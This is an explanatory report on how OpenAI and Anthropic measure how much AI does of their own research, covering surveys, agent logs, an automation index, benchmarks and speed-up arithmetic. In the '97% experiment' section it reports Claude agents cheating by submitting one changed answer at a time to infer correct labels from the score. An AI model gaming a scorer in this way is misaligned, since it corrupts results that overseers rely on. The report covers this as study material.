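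Privacy is a further obstacle, because few people want their employer to record their screen continuously. Staff surveys are easier, and Chan and colleagues propose regular ones that ask about hours saved on each kind of task. But when AI takes over a task so thoroughly that researchers stop thinking of it as part of their job, they may no longer report any time saved on it.

### More ideas than anyone can test

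In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists outside AI labs in the US and UK. The scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, and that they mostly put this time back into research. On a 40-hour week, that means doing about 47 hours' worth of work, a gain of less than 20%. This estimate is as subjective as Anthropic's but much smaller.

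Scientists in general also seem to use AI for different tasks than staff at AI labs do. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, most often used Claude on code. Time savings measured in one group are therefore a poor guide to savings in the other.

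*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that nearly half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. AI had made some stages of research easier but left more work waiting at later ones, including checking AI's output. The backlog could grow even if scientists are testing as many hypotheses as before, since AI may be helping them think of more.

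Something similar has happened at Anthropic, which reports having far more new ideas and tools than its staff can pursue and says that human code review has become a bottleneck. The causes probably differ, since many scientists have to wait for physical experiments, while AI researchers mostly wait for computing power or for one another. In both cases, the time a researcher used to spend on a task can be a poor guide to how much faster research goes once AI does that task.

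## Records of AI agents at work inside labs

Surveys depend on people's memory and judgment, but an agent's log records each request, each command the agent ran and each file it changed. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures from such logs. OpenAI measured how much its researchers used agents and what they used them for. Anthropic took a list of its research tasks and rated how much of each one AI did.

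### How Anthropic's index works

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, describes the main steps. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 headings, of which the 378 most detailed are the task categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model, acting as a judge, assigned automation levels from 0 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale.

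In the sparse-attention project, for example, the researcher might write on Slack that the new model is less accurate than expected and that an agent is looking into it. Anthropic could file this under a category such as "explaining a drop in accuracy," and Claude would search the records to see how people at the company usually do this kind of work. If researchers tell the agent which causes to test, the judge should choose level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. If they only ask for an explanation and check the answer, the judge should choose level 4, where AI leads.

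In the index for August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, more than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, where AI works alone, according to a Korean summary by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. That leaves more than 64% at level 3 and less than 10% at level 2 or below. AI was therefore involved in nearly all the work, but mostly under close direction.

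IT之家 reports that the share at level 4 was under 1% in February. The rise looks enormous partly because it counts work that crosses a single threshold. If all the work that reached level 4 by August had been at level 3 in February, the average level would have risen by only about a quarter of a point. Still, Anthropic has a reason to watch that threshold. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the concern that AI could move from collaborating to leading by making more consequential decisions, such as choosing the direction of research.

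The total also depends on how much each category counts. With equal weights, for example, 26% would mean that AI led about 98 of the 378 categories. To produce a comparable figure, another lab would have to use Anthropic's weights as well as its scale.

In the week of July 13 to 20, according to Park, safety research used 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but 12% of the part that went to AI-led work. Measured by computing power, AI was therefore leading about twice as large a share of safety research as of the company's research overall. One possible reason is that safety experiments usually need less computing power than training a frontier model, so an agent's mistake wastes less. A single week is limited evidence, though, and the result might be different if Anthropic had counted projects or hours.

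Outside experts have had some influence on the method through a workshop Anthropic held, where they looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements. The workshop could improve the design of the index, but it couldn't show whether the judge rated a particular task correctly. Park says outside verification would need a method that labs share and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. As a useful first check, researchers could rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing the judge's ratings.

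### What OpenAI's researchers use agents for

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* eleven days before Anthropic's index came out. Fortune (2026) called it "an unusually granular picture" of automation inside a leading lab. At the start of the year, the median researcher by usage used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher used them every day and consumed more than $600 of computation daily, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The top tenth of the research organization by usage each consumed more than $7,000 a day.

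OpenAI also sorted the tokens that agents produced into categories from Epoch AI's list. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were producing more in every category, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share of the total. So agents had spread from coding into other tasks done mainly by research engineers, but had moved much less into choosing what to work on.

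Token counts are an uneven measure of these changes. An agent that watches a training run overnight may produce thousands of tokens by checking the logs every few minutes and reporting no change. Some of the growth in monitoring could therefore come from agents checking runs more often, rather than from people handing over more of the job.

A second kind of evidence for the growth in technical help is a decline in posts to one of OpenAI's main internal channels for asking other teams for support. OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that took over the questions. The decline fits the falling attendance at office hours and doesn't depend on how much text an agent writes. The evidence that the work has changed is therefore stronger for troubleshooting than for most of the other categories.

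OpenAI's data cannot show whether research scientists and research engineers use agents differently. The appendix defines "researcher" as any member of the research organization, including people who build infrastructure, manage projects or support the work in other ways. The figures cover most but not all agent use, because the tools change so quickly.

The two labs' percentages have different denominators. OpenAI's task mix breaks down only what agents produced, so it omits tasks that people do entirely by themselves. Anthropic's index starts from the company's tasks, so it can include a task that nobody gives to AI and rate it 0. Only Anthropic's method estimates how much of the research AI does, but OpenAI's is better suited to showing how people's use of agents changes from month to month.

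### Agent hours and human hours

Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is about 25 agent-hours per human workday, slightly more than one agent running nonstop for a day.

The ratio would be the same whether every researcher kept one agent running around the clock or a few people ran dozens at once and most ran none, so it doesn't mean that each researcher has the equivalent of three extra colleagues. OpenAI's spending figures suggest that use is very uneven. The company also reports that more of its researchers now run at least four agents at once, counting the subagents that an agent starts for parts of its task.

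An hour of agent time can be worth much more or much less than an hour of human work, so agent hours can't be converted to human hours at a fixed rate. Claude spent two hours tracing the crash in Anthropic's training jobs, which replaced two to three days of human work. In the April project on weak supervisors, the agents got a much better result than the two human researchers, but they used about 800 hours and the humans used perhaps 80.

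*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found a higher ratio. By August, interactive agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. The study covered sales and other staff as well as researchers and counted only interactive agents, so it doesn't show that Anthropic had automated twice as much as OpenAI.

OpenAI also counted experiments. In August, the number per person running them was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so agents don't explain all of the increase. The count also gives small and large runs equal weight, and some researchers may have run more experiments partly because they had switched to smaller models. In August, OpenAI placed new security restrictions on work with its Astra model. The following week, in the training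 work that OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%.

### Code share and code volume

Code provides the clearest record, because a company's software history shows who or what wrote each change. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025. Infobae reported that, in an October securities filing, Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions in September at over 90%.

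Claude's share of the code can rise even if people write as much code as ever. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, their code would make up one eighth of the total, and Claude's share would be 87.5%. Some employees have stopped writing code, but the evidence for that is what they have said, not the code share.

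According to the October filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, compared with eight times in the earlier report. The two may have counted code somewhat differently, but a more than fivefold rise in one quarter can hardly represent a fivefold rise in useful work. Anthropic had already called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain," because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In March, its research staff estimated only a fourfold gain.

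Some of the additional code does work that people would never have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Without Claude, a company would probably have tolerated the errors rather than assign someone to them for that long.

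Code share also measures only part of research. An AI that wrote every line of code in the sparse-attention project would have a code share of 100%, but writing code takes only 25 of the project's 100 hours. If the AI also did all the debugging, 45 hours of work would remain. A lab could reach a code share of 100% while people still chose every experiment and interpreted every result.

### How often agents succeed

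Both labs also use AI to judge whether agents complete the tasks that staff give them. Anthropic sorts its employees' Claude Code sessions into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, which have no clear specification. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on open-ended problems in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

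OpenAI instead groups tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. Agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

Many of those OpenAI successes would count as failures under Anthropic's definition, because a person had to correct the agent along the way. In other interventions, the person may only have supplied a password or answered a question. But the definitions differ so much that comparing the two labs' success rates would be a poor way to judge whose agents are better.

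Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how much the results depend on the definition of success. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by customers, not lab staff, between October 2025 and April 2026. Its strictest measure, verified success, requires both a model's judgment that the session succeeded and hard evidence, such as passing tests or a saved code change. The looser measure requires only partial success. The table includes the results for users whose requests showed at least intermediate knowledge of the task.

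| Sessions | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff, open-ended problems | The agent clearly did the task and needed no corrections | 76% in May 2026 |
| OpenAI research staff, tasks of 4 to 8 human hours | The known outcome was a success, with or without help | Over half of successes involved an intervention |
| Customers, strict measure | A judge saw success, backed by hard evidence | 28% to 33% |
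| Customers, loose measure | A judge saw at least partial success | 91% to 92% |

The customers' two figures describe the same sessions, but one is about three times the other. A session can fall short of verified success either because the agent failed or because the work left no hard evidence. For example, someone who asks an agent to explain how a program works may get an excellent answer without running a test or saving any code.

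Missing evidence is a particular problem for research tasks. OpenAI calculated success rates only for tasks with an outcome it could establish, and excluded those its classifier was uncertain about. In the invented project, debugging would usually qualify because someone can check whether the program still crashes. It is much harder to establish whether someone correctly judged that a computing saving was worth a small loss of accuracy. OpenAI's success rates are therefore probably a better measure of engineering than of research judgment.

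The records also include only tasks that people chose to give to an agent. As agents improve, people give them harder work, which can hold down the overall success rate. Both labs sort tasks by difficulty, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since researchers may still keep for themselves the four-hour tasks they expect an agent to fail.

### AI as the judge

Anthropic uses Claude to judge Claude's success in sessions and to assign the levels in its index. A separate copy does the judging, so an agent can't just declare its own work finished, but the two copies may share blind spots. For example, an agent might test a sparse attention model on texts that were also in its training data, which would make the model look better than it is. If Claude tends to miss this mistake when running experiments, it may well miss it when grading them.

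The study of customers' sessions checked the model's labels against automatic records. In more than 90% of the sessions that the model labeled as creating or modifying code, the records showed that code had changed. This suggests the model's labels are reliable on simple facts, but it is weaker evidence about quality, because Anthropic could not see whether people used the code afterward or threw it away.

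Anthropic's definition of success also depends on how carefully people check. A session counts as a failure if the researcher spots an error and sends the agent back, but the same session may count as a success if the researcher doesn't look closely. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often for a year. Better models are very likely the main reason, since Claude improved greatly on independent tests over the same period. But staff may also be checking less carefully because they have much more to check. Wilmers and colleagues found that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce. Checking a random sample of old sessions for errors that nobody noticed would help separate the two explanations.

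### What the logs leave out

Agent logs start when someone types a request. If the researcher in the sparse-attention project spends an afternoon thinking about what to compare and then talks it over with a colleague, the log contains none of that work. It contains only a short, clear request followed by hours of agent activity. The judge might then rate the task at level 4, because AI did most of it from a general instruction, even though the researcher had done the hardest part before the agent began.

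This problem affects Anthropic's index less than OpenAI's token counts, because the index draws on Slack messages and documents as well as records of agents. It can still miss decisions that people make in conversation or while thinking alone. Those decisions are likely to be disproportionately about research direction, since people have to write to an agent to request code but can drop an idea without telling anyone. Logs therefore probably overstate AI's share of a research scientist's work more than its share of a research engineer's.

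### Companies reporting on themselves

The labs decide what to measure and publish, and both had a stake in the results. OpenAI had announced in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and it said in its report that it had met that goal. Anthropic published its index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, as Wheatley notes, and a rapid rise in automation makes that call more urgent. High figures can also appeal to investors. But a lab whose safety rules depend on how far automation has gone has a reason to prefer low figures, so the direction of the combined bias is hard to guess.

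The closest thing to an outside check is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Lorica, METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, in which it studied employee surveys and internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that the faster progress came mainly from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life." This agrees with the index, which put most work under close human direction and none at level 5. But METR did not rate the same list of tasks, so its assessment doesn't confirm the 26%.

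In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from the assessment had several plausible interpretations, which left both METR's researchers and Anthropic's very uncertain. Even full access to the logs might not be enough to determine how much of the research AI does.

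### The tasks that stay with people

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar accounts of what people still do. At OpenAI, people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic considers people better than AI, for now, at picking important problems, deciding which results to believe and recognizing when to abandon an approach. By either account, people in the sparse-attention project would still choose the direction at the start and judge the results at the end.

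These lists are the companies' descriptions of their own work, and the logs support them only in part. OpenAI's small share of tokens for planning is weak evidence because decisions take few words. The study of customers' sessions used a better method: it listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Anthropic has not shown that its own researchers split decisions with Claude in the same proportions, but the pattern fits what both labs report.

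The labs' accounts are less clear about experiment planning, which takes ten hours in the invented project. OpenAI describes its research intern as carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction, which suggests that people still define many of those tasks. In Anthropic's April project, which had scoring rules from the start, the agents designed every experiment themselves. AI may therefore take over planning sooner on problems with a clear score than on those where researchers must first work out what success would look like.

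People also do new work that neither list includes. Wilmers and colleagues describe Anthropic employees turning to "meta-work," which means monitoring groups of agents and building tools to see what the agents are doing. The company's hiring managers now emphasize autonomy and judgment more, relative to technical expertise and implementation, and junior positions make up a smaller share of its technical hiring. A new research engineer may therefore spend more time supervising agents than building systems.

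## Tests of engineering tasks and research judgment

Logs cover only the tasks that people decide to give an agent. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so it can measure what AI can do, even on tasks for which no lab relies on it yet. But each kind of task needs its own benchmark, and most existing benchmarks test the work of research engineers.

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) arrange the tasks of AI research on a four-rung ladder: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. The lower two rungs roughly match the research engineer's job and the upper two the research scientist's. In January 2026 they knew of several benchmarks for engineering, a few for conducting experiments, and none for the upper two rungs. Researchers have since built tests for parts of ideation.

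The ladder doesn't show where the engineer's work ends. Toner and colleagues assign analyzing results to the engineer but interpreting unexpected results to the scientist, so the ten hours of interpretation in the sparse-attention project could be either's work.

### What the engineering tests ask for

Four public benchmarks and two of OpenAI's internal tests cover much of the engineer's work.

| Test | What the agent gets | What it has to do | How it is scored |
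|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | A published paper's code and data | Rerun everything and report the results | Share of tasks with correct answers about the results |
| PaperBench | A machine learning paper without its code | Write the code and reproduce the findings | An AI judge checks thousands of small requirements |
| MLE-bench | Data and rules from a past machine learning competition | Train a model that predicts well | Whether the entry would have won a medal against people |
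| RE-Bench | A working but weak solution to a research engineering problem | Improve it within a time limit | 0 for the starting solution, 1 for a strong reference solution |
| OpenAI's interview questions | Questions for research engineer candidates | Pick answers and write short programs | Share correct |
| OpenAI's code changes | Company code from just before an employee changed it | Make an equivalent change | Whether hidden tests pass |

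CORE-Bench and PaperBench both involve reproducing research, but PaperBench is much harder. In the sparse-attention project, CORE-Bench would be like rerunning a colleague's finished experiment, and PaperBench would be like building the experiment from the colleague's write-up. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends this kind of test to other sciences.

Most of the early scores are now out of date. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded on about 20% of CORE-Bench in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. When METR published RE-Bench in 2024, agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did about twice as well as the agents when both had 32 hours. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) cites newer evidence that agents are approaching expert researchers' cost-effectiveness on optimization problems similar to those at frontier labs.

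OpenAI's older tests also became saturated. Models could soon answer most of the interview questions, but those take a person about an hour, while a research project takes months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Monorepo-Bench, a later test of changes to the company's code, was becoming saturated too. OpenAI now uses five longer tests instead, which cover debugging research experiments, writing fast low-level code for its own chips, training a small language model, turning a raw model into a more useful one, and competing in machine learning contests.

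The debugging test is the closest to everyday work at a lab. It uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78%, or 32 of the 41. This is fairly strong evidence that AI could do much of the 30 hours of debugging in the invented project, though the test leaves out any bugs that researchers never solved.

In September, OpenAI judged that score to be below its indicative threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a level in its safety framework. Two months later, it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

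OpenAI has also revised MLE-bench, swapping saturated competitions for ones from 2025 and 2026. The new version has 72 problems. It replaces medals with a ranking against solutions that an AI system produced with extra computation, so a score no longer shows how the agent compares with a person. OpenAI considers the new version more informative than the original, although models are closer to saturating it.

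### Making training code run faster

Anthropic runs the same small engineering test on every new Claude model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

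If the original code took 52 minutes to run, Opus 4's version would take about 17 minutes, the person's would take 13, and Mythos Preview's would take one. Mythos Preview's version is 13 times as fast as the person's, but the person's version saves 39 of the 51 minutes that Mythos Preview's does.

In OpenAI's test of training a small language model, the score is the share of training time saved. The best human solution scores 72%, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. On that scale, Anthropic's human figure would be 75% and Mythos Preview's would be 98%. The two tests start from different code, so these figures can't be used to rank the labs' models, but they show how much the scale affects the impression of a superhuman result.

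Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against expecting the same gain in real training. It considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative. The result is good evidence that Claude has far surpassed what a skilled person can do in a working day on this kind of task, but the test doesn't measure whether the code was worth speeding up.

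### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tried to test judgment during research. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step.

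Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done poorly, so neither figure shows that the model has better judgment than the researchers. Suppose a person and a model each choose well 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a test includes only the moments when the person chose badly, the model will still choose well at 80% of them and look far better than the person, although the two are equally good.

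Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Selecting those moments favors the researcher, whereas the first selection favored the models. An overall comparison would require knowing how common each kind of moment is. For example, if one decision in ten led to a detour, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% overall. Many of the comparisons at the other moments might be close, since there may be several good next steps.

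The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either figure alone, because the selection was the same for both models. It still depends on the judge, who knew how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to guess what would have happened with the model's suggestion, because nobody had tried it. The judge could easily have preferred a plausible idea that would have failed for some obscure reason.

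### The 97% experiment

Tests of judgment are more convincing when someone runs the experiments that the AI proposes. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes an April 2026 project in which Claude agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers, compared with 23% for two human researchers. If those two scores were 60% and 80%, the strong model trained by the weak one would reach about 65% with the researchers' methods and just over 79% with the agents'.

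The nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, took five days and cost about $18,000. The two people, both researchers on the project, spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents could invent their own methods, so the comparison doesn't show what two people would have achieved if they had spent the week looking for new ideas.

Besides choosing the problem and writing the scoring rules, people gave each agent a different, loosely described research direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left the directions out, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. This small amount of human direction helped, but perhaps mainly by making the agents explore different ideas rather than by supplying research taste. Wen and colleagues question whether the work needs taste or just diversity.

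The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The best idea worked on both mathematics and coding problems, while the other worked only on mathematics. The researchers also tried one of the top ideas on a production-scale Claude model, which improved by half a point, within the range of random variation.

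In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behavior in models, including deception and flattery. Existing benchmarks could measure all ten, so the agents again had a score to improve, and their best methods significantly reduced each behavior. Such projects are good evidence that agents can design experiments once people have defined success, but much weaker evidence that agents could define success themselves.

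### Newer tests of research taste

TasteVal separates experiment design from coding. The model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious requests. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computation on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two of them attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt as the baseline.

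The main measure is how much computation the model needs to match the expert. If the expert reaches a score in 40 hours and the model does so in 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for the experts. On these tasks, then, AI is now better than good human researchers at choosing experiments and learning from them, which is usually part of the scientist's job.

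Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. These trends are compatible. If an expert's last 20 hours bring only a small improvement, a model that does slightly better early on can match the expert's final score in half the time without going much beyond it.

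Jaffe and Sherburn also found that in the best human attempts, experts first measured how much results varied when nothing was changed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. In the sparse-attention project, a researcher who rarely repeated experiments might report a small loss of accuracy that was only due to chance.

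None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Most of the human work combined existing methods, as did most of the more successful AI attempts. Forty hours on one chip may not reward invention, so these results don't necessarily show that AI lacks originality.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a worthwhile problem. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) comes closer by giving agents a recent paper and letting them decide what to investigate. Six models each proposed five small experiments per paper, working once alone and once as a team, and ranked them by how worthwhile they seemed. Kanke then had other agents attempt every experiment, which made it possible to check how good the rankings were.

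AI judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The agents' favorite was the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment the agent wrote down. This supports the view of some researchers interviewed in 2025 that AI would learn to produce good ideas before it learned to choose among them. The study covered only seven papers, all on language processing, and no human researchers ranked the proposals for comparison.

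*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from AI models with papers published in 2026 and finds that the models' taste falls well short of the research community's. The models were better at finding the directions researchers pursued than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers chose. This is surprising if choosing a direction is the hardest part of research, though a broad direction is also easier to match than a specific approach. A proposal that nobody pursued may still have been good.

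Some tests cover a smaller part of research judgment, predicting the results of experiments. A researcher who can do this reliably can save computation by skipping experiments that would fail. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asks models to predict an experiment's numerical score before anyone runs it, because a choice between two ideas doesn't show how much better the model expects one to be. In a similar test on 1,173 experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a crude guess (that the next score will equal the last one) and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

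### Three tasks from one person's job

Anson Ho, one of the three people behind Epoch AI's task list, ran a less formal test in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026). Ho gave agents three tasks that Epoch AI staff had done, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. The standard was whether Ho would use the result.

In the first task, Claude Code had to recreate an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 adjustable inputs. The site worked, but many of its predictions were badly wrong and some features were missing. Next, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article about a set of forecasting results. Even after two rounds of feedback totaling about 40 comments, Ho thought it would be easier to start again. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude struggled to copy the text. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text to one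 site but made up the footnotes.

Ho ran the trial in February 2026, and newer models would probably do better. At the time, Ho gave AI an even chance of completing the website by late 2027, the transfer by mid-2028, and the article by late 2028 or early 2029. Ho finds the article easier than the website but expected AI to manage it later, because it is harder to say exactly what makes an article good.

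The trial relied on one person's judgment of a few attempts, so it can't measure progress precisely, but it revealed errors that a typical benchmark would miss. An automatic test could easily have confirmed that the website loaded and displayed graphs, but the predictions were wrong, so Epoch AI could not have published it. Some of the 2024 interviewees similarly doubted that passing a well-defined test would help much with real research.

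### Which tasks have no test

Several benchmarks from late 2026 fill some of the gaps in the task list. *ComputeWise* (2026) measures how much chip time research agents waste, and *ARE-bench* (2026) tests agents in real researchers' sessions and workspaces. The table sorts the main tests by Epoch AI's six categories and gives examples of work that none of the tests covers well.

| Category | Tests | Mostly untested |
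|---|---|---|
| Decide | Kanke, for small experiments | Committing a lot of computing power, choosing what goes into the main model |
| Design | Jaffe and Sherburn, *IdeaTaste* | Choosing a measure of success for a new problem |
| Build | MLE-bench, PaperBench, RE-Bench, Anthropic's speed test | Changing a huge codebase when the goal is vague |
| Run | CORE-Bench, *ComputeWise* | Keeping a large cluster working, rescuing a frontier training run |
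| Analyze | OpenAI's debugging test, Anthropic's next-step test | Judging whether a result justifies changing the main model |
| Communicate | Ho's article, as an informal trial | Giving colleagues feedback, explaining decisions |

Tests of engineering work also have gaps. Keeping a cluster running is an engineering job, but few outsiders have a cluster large enough to test it on. Toner and colleagues point out that realistic tests of higher-level work would need a lab's codebase, datasets and records of past experiments. Labs keep that material private, and if they published it, future models might learn the answers in training.

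### Why engineering looks further ahead

Engineering is easier to test because it more often has a fixed goal and a quick check. A task such as "Make this attention code twice as fast without changing its outputs" takes a few minutes to score. Deciding whether reducing attention's compute use was the best use of 100 hours would require carrying out the alternatives. Kanke could test alternatives because each experiment ran for at most 45 minutes on one chip. A lab can't repeat a month-long training run just to find out whether another choice would have been better.

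The gap between AI's engineering and research ability can look larger than it is if engineering tests contain a higher share of tasks with clear goals. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of tasks with clear goals and 60% of tasks with vague ones, whether they involve engineering or research. It will score 84% on an engineering test in which 80% of the tasks have clear goals and 66% on a research test in which only 20% do, an 18-point gap caused entirely by the different mix of tasks.

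Part of the gap is probably real, though. Labs can automatically reward a model each time it succeeds at a task that is quick to check, so models may get much more practice at engineering than at judgment. Judgment tests with a clear score, such as the 97% experiment, may even understate the gap by making AI look like a better scientist than it is, because they remove one of the hardest parts of a scientist's work.

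Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure the effect of a clear goal directly. For four of their tasks, they withheld the scoring method and told the models only that a hidden score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts never attempted the vaguer versions, so their performance might have fallen just as much. A similar experiment on engineering tasks that gave models and human engineers the same vague instructions would help show how much of AI's apparent lead in engineering comes from having a clear goal.

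## From hours on tasks to the speed of research

AI can now do much of a research engineer's work, but research as a whole doesn't speed up by the same factor as the engineering. The overall gain depends on how many hours the engineering used to take and on how the rest of the work changes.

### The hours that remain

Suppose a share p of a project's hours goes to tasks that AI speeds up, and AI makes those tasks s times as fast. If the project originally took one unit of time, the other tasks still take 1 − p, while the faster tasks take p/s instead of p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the speed-up:

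speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the sparse-attention project, coding, debugging and runs take 70 of the 100 hours, so p is 0.7. If AI makes them ten times as fast, they take seven hours, the project takes 37, and the speed-up is about 2.7. Even if AI did them instantly, the other 30 hours would remain, so the speed-up could not exceed about 3.3. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

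| Tasks that AI speeds up | Hours | Speed-up if they go 10 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and runs | 40 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Coding, runs and debugging | 70 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| The same, plus planning and interpreting | 90 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Everything except choosing the direction | 95 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share of tasks that AI has automated is a poor guide to these gains. Choosing the direction, interpreting results and communication account for as many steps as coding, debugging and runs, but they take only 20 hours in total, so making them ten times as fast would make the project only 1.2 times as fast.

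Once AI has made the engineering ten times as fast, speeding it up further saves little time. Doubling the speed again would save 3.5 of the remaining 37 hours, while halving the time spent on everything else would save 15. New work can also offset much of the time saved. If the researcher had to spend 20 hours checking the AI's work, the project would take 57 hours and the speed-up would fall from 2.7 to 1.8.

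### When coding gets cheaper

The formula assumes that the researcher does the same project in the same way, only faster. But when code takes less work to write, people write more of it. Toner and colleagues mention a frontier lab employee who used AI tools to make about a thousand simulated environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built by hand.

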